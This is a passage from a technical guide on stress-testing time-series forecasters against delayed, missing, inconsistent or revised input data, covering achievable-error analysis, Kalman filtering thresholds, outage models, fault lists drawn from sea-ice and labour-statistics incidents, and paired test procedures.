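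The unavoidable rise in error depends heavily on how predictable the series is from fresh data. If each value were 0.99 times the last plus noise, the clean error would be only 0.02, and a 12-hour delay would raise the achievable error 11.6-fold. A model that is accurate on fresh data and has a degradation ratio of 12 at that delay would then be close to the best possible. With a factor of 0.5, the clean error would be 0.75, and no delay could raise the achievable error by more than a third. An equally accurate model with a ratio of only 2 would have an error of 1.5, well above the error of 1 from always forecasting the long-run average. Ratios from different series are therefore hard to compare unless each is reported with the achievable error.

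### Knowing how old the data are

The best multiplier changes with the delay, so a forecaster can reach the achievable error only if it has information about the delay. Suppose readings are equally likely to be fresh or 12 hours late, and the forecaster receives the value but no timestamp. Its best option is to multiply every reading by 0.58, the average of 0.90 and 0.25, which gives an average error of 0.67. With a timestamp, the average error would be 0.56. The timestamp is itself an input, so a tester has to decide whether to count it among the inputs that remain. Counting it usually makes sense because most data feeds include one, and a model's failure to use it should then be treated as excess loss.

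Researchers in wireless communications call this delay the age of information, which is the present time minus the time when the source produced the newest data received. *Freshness-Aware Constrained Sensing-Aided Beam Prediction with Knowledge Distillation* (2026) feeds the age to a network that predicts a radio beam's direction from camera images, so that the network can allow for old images. The paper notes that earlier work had mostly used age to decide when to send data.

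### When older data give better forecasts

In the worked example, achievable error rises with every hour of delay. In other tasks it can fall at first, as Shisher, Sun and Hou (2024) found in *Timely Communications for Remote Inference*. They trained separate networks for different data ages on five tasks. When the networks predicted a video frame from two earlier ones, error rose steadily with age. When they predicted a robot's state from that of the robot it was following, error fell until the data were 25 time steps old, then rose. The follower received its leader's state 20 to 40 steps late, so a slightly old leader state predicted the follower's movements better than the current one.

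A temperature reading from 24 hours ago is more relevant to predicting the next hour's temperature than one from 12 hours ago, because it comes from the same part of the daily cycle.

Shisher and Sun analyse a series in which each value is 0.1 times the previous value, plus 0.8 times the value four steps back, plus noise. If we ignore a small measurement noise, their formula gives the lowest achievable error from a single reading as 0.90 of the series' variance when the reading is one step old, 0.98 at two steps, 0.93 at three and 0.32 at four.

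The drop occurs because the forecaster has only one reading. Shisher and Sun prove that the lowest achievable error never falls as the data age if the forecaster's window covers at least as many past values as the process depends on, which is four in this case. A simpler argument applies to any forecaster that stores everything it receives. It can always ignore its newest reading and forecast from the older ones, so fresh data cannot raise its lowest achievable error.

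A dip in an estimated curve of achievable error therefore suggests that the estimate is wrong. The reference model's window is probably too short, and the tester should lengthen it. If that is impractical, the tester can use, for each delay, the lowest error found at that delay or any longer one. This correction is fair only if the live system keeps its old readings.

Shisher and colleagues explicitly assume that the delay is unrelated to what the sensor measures, and all these curves depend on that assumption. It would fail if storms damaged the links that carry rainfall data. Long delays would then occur mainly in stormy weather, which may be harder to forecast even with fresh data, and a curve measured by delaying data from ordinary days would underestimate the loss.

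When a model has several inputs, each can be delayed by a different amount. *Multimodal Remote Inference* (2025) treats the expected error as a function of the ages of the data from all the sources. For a forecaster with four feeds, each between 0 and 12 whole hours late, there are 28,561 possible combinations of ages, so a tester can measure the error for only a small fraction of them.

### When the process causes the abrupt failure

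A delay in the worked example can never push the achievable error above 1, because the series always drifts back towards its average. In some other processes, small errors in estimating the state grow until a new reading corrects them. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) studies such processes with the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy readings. The filter predicts the next value from its current estimate, then corrects the prediction when a reading arrives. In the paper, each reading arrives with probability λ, independently of the others, and if none arrives, the filter carries its prediction forward. The paper shows that no other estimator has a lower error variance given the same readings, provided the process is linear and the noise is normally distributed. The filter's error is therefore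 the achievable error for these processes.

Suppose that the tracked quantity is multiplied by a at each step, with the size of a above 1, and also receives some noise. Each lost reading multiplies the squared error by a² and adds the variance of the noise. A reading that arrives brings the error back down to a limited level. Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, derives the consequence in a few lines. The probability that exactly the last j readings were lost is λ(1 − λ)^j, and by then the squared error has grown by a factor of a^(2j). The average squared error therefore contains the sum

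Σ [ a² (1 − λ) ]^j, over j = 0, 1, 2, …

which is finite only if a²(1 − λ) is below 1. The average error stays bounded only if

λ > 1 − 1/a²

For a growth factor of size 1.25, the threshold is 0.36. Sinopoli and colleagues also give formulas for lower and upper bounds on the average squared error of the one-step prediction. With the noise variances from their example (1 for process noise and 2.5 for measurement noise), the formulas give the following bounds.

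| Share of readings that arrive | Lower bound on error | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 12 |
| 40% | 16 | 40 |
| 37% | 64 | 155 |
| 36% or less | No bound | No bound |

The error is 3.2 when every reading arrives, at least five times that when 60% of readings are lost, and at least twenty times that when 63% are lost. Sinopoli and colleagues report a simulation in which the error was about a thousand times smaller with 60% of readings lost than with 70% lost. No other method could have avoided the rise in error, but a tester who saw only the error curve would probably blame the filter.

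A poorly adapted filter can fail when a better one would still work. Sinopoli and colleagues compare their filter, which adjusts the weight of each reading to the uncertainty of its current estimate, with one that always uses the same weight. If the fixed weight is the best one for complete data, their formula puts that filter's threshold at 45% of readings arriving. When between 36% and 45% arrive, the fixed-weight filter's average error is unbounded even though a bounded error was achievable, so the filter's design causes the abrupt failure in this range.

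The same losses do much less harm to forecasts of a series that returns to its average. In the worked example, if the forecaster knows how old its latest reading is, the lowest achievable error is 0.39 when 36% of readings arrive and 0.70 when 10% arrive. This error rises smoothly as fewer readings arrive, so a sudden jump in a model's error on that series would have to come from the model.

Censi questions how much the threshold means. It applies to the average squared error, and the average absolute error has a lower threshold of 1 − 1/|a|, which is 0.2 for a growth factor of 1.25. The thresholds differ because rare, long runs of losses dominate the average squared error. At an arrival rate of 0.3, the probability that the last 20 readings were all lost is only 0.0008, but such a run multiplies the squared error by about 7,500. At most other times the error is modest, and about half the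 time the newest reading is no more than one step old. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2009), a later paper with the same main title, uses a weaker requirement, that the error stay within some limit with high probability at all times. Meeting it never takes a higher arrival rate than keeping the average squared error bounded.

Censi's objection seems right for operators who can tolerate an occasional enormous miss. They might not notice anything special at 36%. For flood warnings or aircraft, though, the rare long outage matters most, and an average that ignores it would be the wrong measure. Reporting the median error and a high percentile alongside the mean would show the difference.

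The exact formula holds for a single quantity and for some larger systems. In general, Sinopoli and colleagues could only find lower and upper bounds on the threshold. The lower bound is 1 − 1/a², where a is the system's largest growth factor. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) computes the threshold for a much wider class of linear systems. The growth factor is rarely known for learned forecasters, so testers usually have to find such thresholds by experiment.

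### The best forecast for each pattern of gaps

How much a missing input raises the achievable error depends on how well the other inputs predict it. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and x₂ is missing. If their correlation is 0.9, the best forecast is 1.9 x₁, because x₁ also predicts most of x₂, and the achievable error is 0.19. A model that replaces x₂ with its average and keeps its old weights will predict x₁ alone, with an error of 1, of which 0.81 is excess loss. If the two inputs are uncorrelated, the same model gives the best possible forecast, and the whole error of 1 is unavoidable.

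*Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues, 2020) works out the general case for a linear outcome and normally distributed inputs. For each pattern of missing inputs, the lowest achievable error is the ordinary noise plus the variance of the missing inputs' contribution, given the inputs that remain. The best forecast is linear within each pattern, but its weights differ between patterns. If the inputs are not normally distributed, the best forecast can be nonlinear even within a single pattern. For example, if x₂ is roughly the exponential of x₁, the best forecast of x₁ + x₂ from x₁ alone is x₁ + exp(x₁).

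If each of p inputs can be present or absent, there are 2^p patterns of missing inputs, and each may have a different best forecast. Fitting a separate linear model for every pattern takes 2^(p−1)(p + 2) parameters, which is 48 for four inputs but about 218 million for 24. According to the error bounds in the same paper, separate models beat a single linear model with missing-value flags only when the number of training records is far above 2^p/p, or about 700,000 for 24 inputs. Google's flood model uses four weather products on each of 365 days. If any product could be missing on any day, there would be more than 10^439 patterns.

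The pattern of gaps can be evidence about the outcome. If storms come on 10% of days, and a rain gauge fails on half of the stormy days but only 5% of the others, then the probability of a storm when the reading is missing is 53%. On days with no reading, a forecaster that still predicts 10% has a mean squared error of 0.43, against 0.25 for one that predicts 53%. *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) points out that the best forecast can depend on which values are missing even when the gaps have no direct effect on the outcome.

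*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) defines one achievable error for forecasters that may use only the observed values and another for those that may also use the pattern of gaps. Deleting readings at random from an archive destroys any link between the gaps and the weather, so the resulting estimate of achievable error will be too high for a live system whose gaps are informative. But this link may be fragile. If someone replaces a gauge that fails in storms with a sturdier one, a missing reading stops being a sign of a storm, and a model that had learned the old link would issue false alarms.

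### Retraining to estimate achievable error

In real forecasting, nobody knows the process being forecast exactly, so testers usually retrain a model instead of using the formulas above. They damage the training inputs in the same way as the test inputs, leave the outcomes unchanged, train a new model on this data and score it on a separate period with the same damage. Gauch and colleagues made such reference models for river forecasts by training models specifically on each smaller set of weather products.

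Retraining for a chosen pattern needs much less data than the 2^p possible patterns might suggest, because a tester who starts from a complete archive can remove the same inputs from every record and train each model on the whole archive. In the analysis by Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues, the data already have gaps, so each pattern's model learns only from the records with that pattern. The obstacle for the tester is the number of models. Testing every single loss and every pair of losses among 24 inputs would take 300 models, which is feasible if they are small but takes a great deal of computation if they are large. Many patterns probably matter little. In *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025) call retraining for every pattern "optimal, yet impractical" and come close to its performance in wind-power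 forecasting with a few well-chosen subsets.

One flexible model can also serve as the reference for many severities. Shisher and colleagues report that a single network that receives the data age as an input performs similarly to separate networks trained for each age, provided it is large enough. For missing inputs, one model can be trained on data whose gaps have been filled in. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible learner, this reaches the lowest achievable error for almost any smooth way of filling the gaps, even if the filled-in values are inaccurate. Filling places the records with each pattern of missing values on their own surface in the input space, so the learner can almost always identify the pattern and apply the right forecast.

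The retraining is essential to this result, because without it even a perfect filler followed by a perfect clean-data model can do worse than the best possible forecast. Suppose the outcome is the square of a missing input that has an expected value of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. Putting 10 into the clean-data model gives 100, but the average outcome is 10² + 5² = 125. The gap grows with the curvature of the relation and with the uncertainty about the missing value, and it is zero when the relation is linear.

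Data are limited in practice, and the function the learner must fit may jump sharply between patterns of missing inputs, which makes it hard to learn. However, *Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) found in experiments on 19 datasets that more accurate filling made only a minor difference to predictions on real data with powerful models. Flags marking the filled values helped even when the gaps were completely random. Simple filling with flags is therefore a reasonable default for a reference model, though these results do not come from time series with long outages.

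Any estimate made this way will tend to be too high, because a real model can at best equal the achievable error. The estimated excess loss is then too low, and a careless tester can make a forecaster look good by comparing it with a badly trained reference. Some precautions help:

- Give the reference model the same tuning effort and the same length of history as the forecaster under test.
- Train it several times from different random starting points, since differences between runs can be as large as a small excess loss.
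- If any other model, including the one under test, has a lower error on the damaged inputs, use that error as the estimate instead.

The tester can also try the procedure on simulated data from the worked example. At a delay of 12 hours, a well-trained reference should have an error close to 0.94. If the error is 1.1, the training method is adding error of its own, and its estimates for real data are probably also too high.

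## Choosing the input faults and their severities

A degradation curve and an estimate of achievable error each describe one kind of fault, so the tester has to choose the faults before measuring anything. Live feeds tend to fail for a reason, for hours or weeks at a time, and often several fail at once. Deleting random values from an archive is the easiest fault to program, but live feeds rarely fail that way.

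### Following the data from sensor to model

Reliability engineers list possible faults using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They go through a machine part by part, recording how each part can fail and how each failure would affect the whole. For a forecaster, the parts are the links in its data chain: the sensor, the communications line, the provider's processing, the published product and the software that prepares the model's input. At each link the tester asks what can fail, how often, for how long, and what numbers the model would then receive. Those numbers depend on every later link, because software may pass on a gap, fill it or hide it.

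Satellite measurements of sea ice show how much disruption a single data chain can undergo. In *Reliable AI Sea Ice Forecasts Depend on Sustained Observations*, Eayrs, Labe and colleagues (2026) count dozens of AI systems that forecast sea ice, up from hardly any a decade ago, and warn that the observations needed to stress-test them remain sparse. The US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) keeps a record of ice cover that goes back to 1978. Until recently, its data came from SSMIS, a microwave instrument on US military satellites.

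The first fault was in a sensor on the F17 satellite, where one SSMIS channel began to return bad data on 5 April 2016. NSIDC suspended processing until it could switch to the same instrument on another satellite. The later faults were in delivery. Gaps appeared in late April 2025, and NSIDC told users to expect them daily because the Defense Department was giving SSMIS processing a lower priority. According to NSIDC's *SSMIS Data Discontinuation Affecting Sea Ice Index and Sea Ice CDR* (2025), the center learned on 24 June that the supply would end by 30 June, which left six days to find a substitute. NSIDC's *SSMIS data processing extended through 31 July 2025* (2025) announced that the supply would continue for another month. It also pointed users to a prototype product, available with a one-week delay, from the Japanese instrument AMSR2.

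The replacement also introduced an inconsistency. NSIDC's *Sea Ice Index Transitioning to Version 4 with AMSR2 Data* explains that the center's main index uses AMSR2 for every value from 1 January 2025 and leaves earlier values unchanged. AMSR2 places the ice edge slightly further in, so the series has a small step at that date. Meier (2026), in *Assessment of sensor change on long-term NSIDC DAAC passive microwave sea ice*, compared the two sensors over 2023–2025. Arctic ice extent from AMSR2 was almost the same in winter but 3–4% lower in summer. In the Antarctic, the difference was at most 0.5% from March to November and peaked at 4–5% around the new year.

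A tester could turn this history into the following fault list for a sea-ice forecaster. The last row is not based on a recorded case, but any system that saves its input files could fail that way.

| Failure | What the forecaster receives | Unit of severity | Levels to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor channel goes bad | Wrong ice maps until someone stops the feed | Days of bad data | 1 to 7, for want of a published figure |
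| The provider's processing slows | Missing days | Share of days missing | From a few per cent to all |
| The substitute product runs late | Correct maps, but old ones | Days late | 1 to 7 |
| A new sensor replaces the old one | Slightly less ice, mainly at the edge | Percentage change in extent | 1 to 5 |
| Software reuses its last saved file | An old map under today's date | Days since the last real file | 1 to 7 |

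Going through the chain also shows which inputs can fail from the same cause. NSIDC's notice about sporadic delivery lists nine datasets that depend on SSMIS. A forecasting model that used three of them might seem to have two backups, but all three would fail together, so a test that removed them one at a time would miss the most likely case.

The full list of faults is usually too long to test. Engineers often score each failure from 1 to 10 for its consequences, its frequency and the difficulty of detecting it, then multiply the scores to set priorities. The product can be misleading because the scores are only ranks. For example, 10 × 2 × 3 and 4 × 5 × 3 both equal 60, though the first failure may be a disaster and the second a nuisance. It seems safer to keep rare faults with serious consequences on the list whatever their product. FMEA manuals call the score for consequences "severity",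 but here severity means the strength of the fault.

### Forms of delay, gap and inconsistency

When a feed is late, the newest reading is old but keeps its true timestamp. Software can also reissue the last reading as current, which hides its age. Stratigakos and Andrianesis describe this reissuing as standard practice in wind-power forecasting, where operators fill gaps with the last measured value. The tester should simulate whichever case occurs in the live system.

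A wrong timestamp puts a correct value at the wrong time. For a signal that consists only of a daily cycle, a clock error of h hours causes a mean squared input error of 2(1 − cos(15°h)) times the signal's variance. This multiple is 0.07 for a one-hour error, which is common when clocks change, and 4 for a twelve-hour error. It returns to zero at 24 hours, so a larger clock error does not always cause a larger input error.

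Gaps can be scattered single readings, blocks of readings, or the loss of a whole source. In autumn 2025 a lapse in US federal funding caused several kinds of fault in figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). BLS never collected October's household survey, which supplies the unemployment rate, so that month's data are permanently missing. It published the October figures from its survey of employers late, with November's. For the consumer price index, BLS carried rents forward from April, so the rent index for October showed no change. A forecaster reading that index would receive an ordinary-looking number that contains no October rents.

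How the gap appears in the file matters too. In its database, BLS marks a missing value with a dash and leaves out the changes calculated from it. The missing October value therefore removes two monthly changes, September to October and October to November. A program written to read only numbers may stop at the dash or convert it to zero.

Inconsistent values can come from stuck sensors, which repeat one reading, or from drifting sensors, whose error grows too slowly for a check on sudden jumps to catch. A change of units is sometimes obvious, as when a temperature feed switches from Celsius to kelvin and every value rises by 273. But if a traffic feed switches from miles per hour to kilometres per hour, 30 becomes 48, which is still a believable speed. Providers can introduce such errors without telling anyone. In July 2025, ECMWF corrected a wrong viewing angle in its AMSR2 data that dated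 from February 2023 and came from an undocumented change at EUMETSAT, the European weather-satellite agency.

### Figures that change after publication

A revised series is inconsistent with its earlier version. In an epidemic, laboratories report some cases days late. Suppose 1,000 people fall ill every day and 60% of cases reach the authorities by the next day. The latest count will always be about 600, while counts for earlier days will be closer to 1,000, so a model trained on final counts will treat a steady epidemic as a shrinking one.

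US employment figures have a slower version of the same problem. BLS estimates monthly employment from a sample of employers and once a year adjusts the total to near-complete counts from unemployment-insurance tax records. In the February 2026 adjustment, BLS (2026) put the error at −861,000 jobs, or −0.5%. Over the previous ten years the adjustment had averaged 0.2% in size and never exceeded 0.3%, so a tester who used the ten-year maximum as the upper limit would have set it too low. For the next adjustment, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimates −79,000 jobs, or −0.1%, with the final figure due in February 2027.

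Whether 0.5% is a mild fault depends on how the model uses the series. Reuters reported that the same release lowered BLS's figure for 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000. The revision barely changes the input to a model that uses the level of employment, but it reduces the input to one that uses the yearly change by more than two-thirds.

If someone has saved earlier versions of the data, the tester can use the real revisions instead of simulating them. These versions, called as-of data, show the data as they stood at a past moment. Without them, the tester has to model the revisions, including their direction, because errors that mostly point one way distort an average more than errors that cancel.

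### What the gaps depend on

Statisticians classify missing data by what makes a value go missing. Let M be the pattern of gaps, O the values that arrived and U the values that did not.

- Gaps are completely random if P(M | O, U) = P(M). A sensor whose battery dies of old age is close to this.
- Gaps depend on observed data if P(M | O, U) = P(M | O). An operator might switch off a gauge whenever a nearby thermometer shows frost. The textbook name for this case is "missing at random", which misleads most people who meet it for the first time.
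- Gaps depend on the missing value if U still affects the probability of M once O is known. A flood that washes away the river gauge is an example.

Random deletion simulates only the first case, which is a poor assumption when storms or emergencies cause the gaps. Storms cut power and damage masts when the readings are most unusual. The BLS gap has a similar problem. The funding lapse that stopped the survey also put many federal employees on leave, so October was probably not a typical month for employment.

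A test that deletes readings at random can greatly underestimate the error that real faults cause. The rain gauge from the last section, for example, failed more often in storms, which came on 10% of days but accounted for 53% of the days without a reading. Suppose that without the gauge a forecaster's squared error is 2 in calm weather and 20 in storms. Its average squared error on days without a reading would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 in the test, but 0.47 × 2 + 0.53 × 20 ≈ 11.5 in actual use.

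Part of that difference arises because storms are hard to forecast even with good inputs. If the clean error is 1 in calm weather and 5 in storms, the degradation ratio, calculated against the clean error for the same mix of days, is 2.7 under random deletion and 3.7 in service. Random deletion would therefore understate both the effect of the fault and the error that users experience.

Real gaps often have a pattern. In *Existence Precedes Value*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 31 datasets with anywhere from under 0.1% to over 89% of values missing. Sixteen of them record hourly sales at an online retailer, and their gaps follow quiet hours, holidays and failures in the data pipeline. Predictable gaps help the forecast only when their cause is related to the quantity being forecast. When Hu and colleagues removed blocks of values from complete datasets, their model predicted well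 which future readings would be missing, but this did not improve its forecasts of the values.

The tester can use logs to check whether outages depend on observed data, for example by comparing the outage rate on days when neighbouring stations reported storms with the rate on other days. Dependence on the missing values themselves is harder to detect because the comparison requires those values. Sometimes they can be recovered later. Stratigakos and Andrianesis mention wind-farm measurements that operators cannot get in real time but can retrieve afterwards. If nothing can be recovered, the tester can run the fault twice, once with random gaps and once with the gaps concentrated in extreme conditions, and report both results. The tester also needs to check for missing outcomes, because a flood that destroys a gauge also removes the flow measurement needed to score the forecast.

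### A two-state model of outages

Random deletion's second defect is that it mostly produces short gaps. Stratigakos and Andrianesis use a model that is almost as simple but can produce long outages. At each time step, a working feed goes down with probability p, and a feed that is already down stays down with probability c.

An outage lasts exactly k steps with probability c^(k−1)(1 − c), so its average length is

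1 / (1 − c)

In the long run, outages must start as often as they end. If π is the share of readings missing, then (1 − π)p = π(1 − c), which gives

π = p / (p + 1 − c)

Stratigakos and Andrianesis tested settings ranging from p = 0.05 and c = 0, where every outage lasts one step and just under 5% of readings are missing, to p = 0.2 and c = 0.9, where outages last 10 steps on average and two-thirds of readings are missing. Their wind-farm data has a reading every 15 minutes, so the longest average outage was two and a half hours. Their forecaster takes the latest three readings from each of eight wind farms. The last column of the table gives the probability that all three readings from one farm are missing, which is πc².

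| p (outage starts) | c (outage continues) | Average length in steps | Share missing | Latest three all missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 10 | 33% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 | 33% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 50% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 10 | 67% | 54% |

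In two of these rows, a third of readings are missing, but the farm's latest three readings are all missing 27% of the time in one row and 21% in the other. If readings went missing independently at the same rate, all three would be missing less than 4% of the time. Reports of such tests should therefore give the average outage length as well as the share of readings missing.

Both settings can come from a log. The average outage length gives c, and p is 1 divided by the average number of working steps between outages. The model will fit badly if the log mixes brief interruptions with rare long failures, because it makes long outages very unlikely. With an average outage of 10 steps, for example, only 0.5% of outages last longer than 50 steps. It is better to draw outage lengths directly from such a log.

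The basic model also leaves out the weather, which a tester can include by using a higher p during storms in the archive. The tester also needs to account for equipment that farms share. If eight farms each lose a third of their readings independently, all eight are missing at once about 0.015% of the time, or about five readings a year. If the farms share one communications line and it causes all the outages, all eight are missing at once a third of the time.

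### Setting severity from logs

Forecasting datasets are seldom a good guide to how severe faults get. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Fidel-TS*, built six datasets from live data services. Sensor downtime was the highest of the six for solar panels in Calgary, at 0.155%, or about four days per site in seven years. If outages in an hourly series lasted ten hours on average, that rate would mean one every nine months, and a three-month test period could easily contain none. Xu and colleagues chose their sources partly for reliability, so other feeds may be much worse.

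Their repairs show how preparing a dataset can change its faults. They filled short gaps by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side, which a live system cannot do until the next reading arrives. For long gaps, they entered zeros and added a text note about the downtime. A model that takes only numbers would not receive the note, and a zero in a traffic-speed series could also mean that traffic had stopped.

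Operators' logs are more useful for choosing faults and their severities. ECMWF's log for 2025 includes a satellite that sent bad wave heights for about six orbits, or some ten hours. After a cyber attack on a telecommunications hub in South Africa, reports from weather stations and balloons were disrupted for 20 days. The Japanese satellite Himawari-9 was out for 46 days, although ECMWF started using the satellite's predecessor after 23 days. Himawari-9's data returned on 26 November, but ECMWF did not use them again until 3 December.

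Severity levels should reflect how many forecasts each outage affects. Suppose a log contains 99 outages of one hour and one of 500 hours. The median outage lasts one hour, but the long outage accounts for 83% of the hours without data, so a test at the median would represent only a small part of the problem. Taking percentiles over affected hours instead of over outages avoids this. Adding a level beyond the worst outage on record allows for longer outages that a short log may not include.

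Logs also omit faults that nobody noticed, and the AMSR2 angle error went uncorrected for more than two years. Some entries are wrong. One in ECMWF's log, written in November 2025, dates the start of the Himawari-9 outage to October 2026.

Testers who have no log, or who want to compare datasets, usually use a standard scale. Windmann and colleagues run each fault from severity 0 to 1. At 1, a drifting sensor is off by 0.75 standard deviations of its normal readings, and a gap covers half of the input window. They chose these maximums to make datasets comparable, without estimating how often such faults occur, and they caution that equal severity need not mean an equal physical fault. For example, outdoor temperature might have a standard deviation of 10 °C, so a drift of severity 1 would be 7.5 °C, and the thermometer would be plainly broken. In an office with a standard deviation of 1 °C,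 the same severity would be a drift of 0.75 °C, which could be ordinary calibration error.

A scale of this kind also doesn't measure how much a fault harms the forecast. ECMWF's automatic alarms, as Dahoui describes them, grade an anomaly by how far it is from the expected values and how long it persists. In a snapshot from April 2026, anomalous humidity readings at individual land stations had the highest grade, while the loss of every SSMIS channel from one satellite was a grade lower. That order is sensible for deciding what to investigate, but losing the satellite channels would probably damage a global forecast more.

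The sea-ice figures have the same limitation. Meier found the largest differences between the sensors near the ice edge and almost none inside the pack, so a 3–4% change in total extent could matter a great deal to a ship routing along the edge but hardly at all to a station deep in the ice. A tester who uses a standard scale can guard against this by also giving each level in physical units, such as degrees, hours or kilometres, so that people who know the instrument can judge whether the fault is plausible and how much it would affect them.

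## Running the test and computing the scores

After choosing the faults and severities, the tester runs the forecaster twice on each test case, once with clean inputs and once with faulty ones, and scores both forecasts against the true outcome. The season, the weather and the difficulty of the case are the same for both forecasts, so any systematic difference in error comes from the fault. The benchmarks by Windmann et al. and Zhao et al. both pair forecasts this way.

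### The paired test

For one trained forecaster, the steps are:

1. Fix a set of test windows from a period after the training data. Each window contains an input history and the outcomes that followed it.
2. Forecast every window from its clean history and record the error.
3. For each kind of fault and each severity, damage the same histories, leave the outcomes alone, forecast again and record the new error.
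4. Repeat step 3 with new random draws wherever the fault has a random part, such as the position of a gap. Every forecaster in a comparison gets the same draws.
5. Run the fallback forecast and the retrained reference model on the same damaged histories, so that each severity has a fault-time error E, an achievable error A and a fallback error B.

Pairing saves the most test windows when faults are mild. In the worked example, where each hourly value is 0.9 times the last plus noise, a one-hour delay raises the mean squared error from 0.19 to 0.35. To estimate that rise to a given precision, a tester needs 55 paired windows where two separate sets would need 100 windows each, because both forecasts miss the same noise in the outcome and part of it cancels when their errors are compared. With a 12-hour delay, pairing saves only 4%, because the delay causes most of the variation.

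A test can set fault severity at fixed levels or draw it at random. Zhao and colleagues use five levels, with 20 pairs of windows for each combination of dataset, fault and level. Windmann and colleagues draw a new severity between 0 and 1 for each of 10,000 windows. Random draws work well for estimating the average error over the whole scale, but they leave few windows at any one severity, so a sudden jump in error is harder to see. Fixed levels therefore suit a test for graceful degradation better.

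Reference points make a sweep easier to interpret. In *t0*, a report on a family of pretrained forecasters, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) predicted German electricity prices using two other forecasts, one of demand and one of wind and solar generation. They shifted these inputs in time by up to 64 hours in either direction, and a 16-hour shift roughly doubled the error. For comparison, they also ran the model with the hours of each input in random order, and with both inputs removed. The model did better with scrambled inputs than with none, presumably because it could still learn their general level.

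### Including the data checks

In service, software usually cleans the data before the model receives it, which can reduce or worsen the effect of a fault. The tester should therefore introduce faults into the raw feed and then run the operator's own checks and gap-filling on it.

Windmann and colleagues instead put faults directly into the model's prepared input. Their largest spike is 7.5 standard deviations high. A live system with a range check would delete such a reading, leaving the model with a gap, though they point out that many live systems have no such check. They also fill every gap with the last valid value and don't indicate to the model that anything was missing, so a forecaster designed to use missing-value flags gets no benefit from them. In the tests by Meyer and colleagues, the t0 model receives a flag for every missing value, so the two sets of results are not directly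 comparable even at the same share of missing data. Flags help only with gaps that the software can detect. A stuck sensor keeps sending plausible values, so flagging it would require a separate fault detector.

The outcomes used for scoring also need checking for missing values. In Windmann and colleagues' Beijing air-quality data, 1.34% of the test values to be forecast were missing at the source and were replaced with the last available value. The share is small, but these filled-in values favour a forecaster that repeats the last value, so leaving them out of the score would be safer.

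### Keeping test faults out of training and selection

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the best. Windmann and colleagues train up to 40 versions for each dataset and choose the one with the lowest error on clean validation data. They therefore choose without using the test faults, as a developer would who doesn't yet know what will go wrong. When they selected versions of their robustness methods on damaged validation data, the choice changed in 18 of 28 searches, but their main conclusions held.

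A developer with good fault logs could reasonably use damaged data to select a model. The score would then measure accuracy under expected faults, and the developer would still need a later test period and new random draws to compute it.

Training on the same faults used in the test is a bigger problem, because a model can learn to recognise the marks that one fault generator leaves. Windmann and colleagues reserve seven kinds of fault for training and score models on eight others. Some of the scored faults closely resemble training faults. For example, one training fault fills short bursts of missing data with the last value, and one scored fault fills a single longer gap in the same way. Others differ more. The training faults multiply readings by up to 2, while a scored fault shrinks them to as little as a quarter of their value. A good result is evidence that the training carries over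 to similar faults, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to unfamiliar ones.

Zhao and colleagues suggest publishing the fault generator but scoring models on combinations of settings that no participant has seen. This stops developers from tuning to particular settings, though they can still prepare for each kind of fault.

The reference model for achievable error is the one exception, since it has to train on the scored faults.

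### Where to place a fault

Placing gaps at random can make a serious fault look harmless. Suppose a forecaster takes the last 96 hours as input but, as in the worked example, only the newest reading matters. A 12-hour gap can occupy 85 positions in that history, and only one of them includes the newest reading. In that position, software that fills gaps by repeating the last value gives the model a 12-hour-old reading, and the error is 1.35. In the other 84 positions, the error stays at 0.19. The average error over random positions is 0.20, a degradation ratio of 1.07, compared with 7.1 when the gap is at the end.

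Zhao and colleagues avoid this by looking for the stretches of history that matter most. They score each candidate stretch W with a weighted sum:

S(W) = λ₁ S_change + λ₂ S_cycle + λ₃ S_detail + λ₄ S_hide

S_change is high if a simple predictor fitted to one half of the stretch does badly on the other half, which suggests that the series' behaviour changed there. S_cycle is high near the peaks and troughs of the main cycle. S_detail measures how much the series fluctuates within the stretch. S_hide measures how much a reference forecaster's forecast changes when the stretch is hidden from it. The fault is then placed at random among the highest-scoring stretches.

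The resulting errors are closer to a worst case than to an average and should be reported that way. Where the faults are placed depends partly on the reference forecaster, so a model that relies on other parts of the history may get an easier test. Placing the faults in each model's own most sensitive stretch would remove that advantage, but the models would then face different faults and the comparison would be less direct.

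A live outage starts at the newest reading, grows until the feed returns, and then moves back through the history as new readings arrive. With a 96-hour history, a 12-hour outage affects 107 successive hourly forecasts. The newest reading is missing in 12 of them, or 11%, compared with about 1% when the gap is placed at random. In the worked example, the average error is 0.94 over those 12 forecasts and 0.27 over all 107. To test this kind of fault, the tester can put the outage at a fixed time in the archive and run every forecast from the start of the outage until the gap has left the history, which also measures recovery.

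### Replaying as-of data

A simulated fault is only as realistic as the tester's assumptions about what goes wrong. If someone has saved as-of data, the tester can instead give the forecaster exactly what was available on each past date. The test can still be paired by scoring forecasts from the as-of data and forecasts from the final data against the same outcome. The as-of forecasts give the fault-time error, and the final-data forecasts give the clean error.

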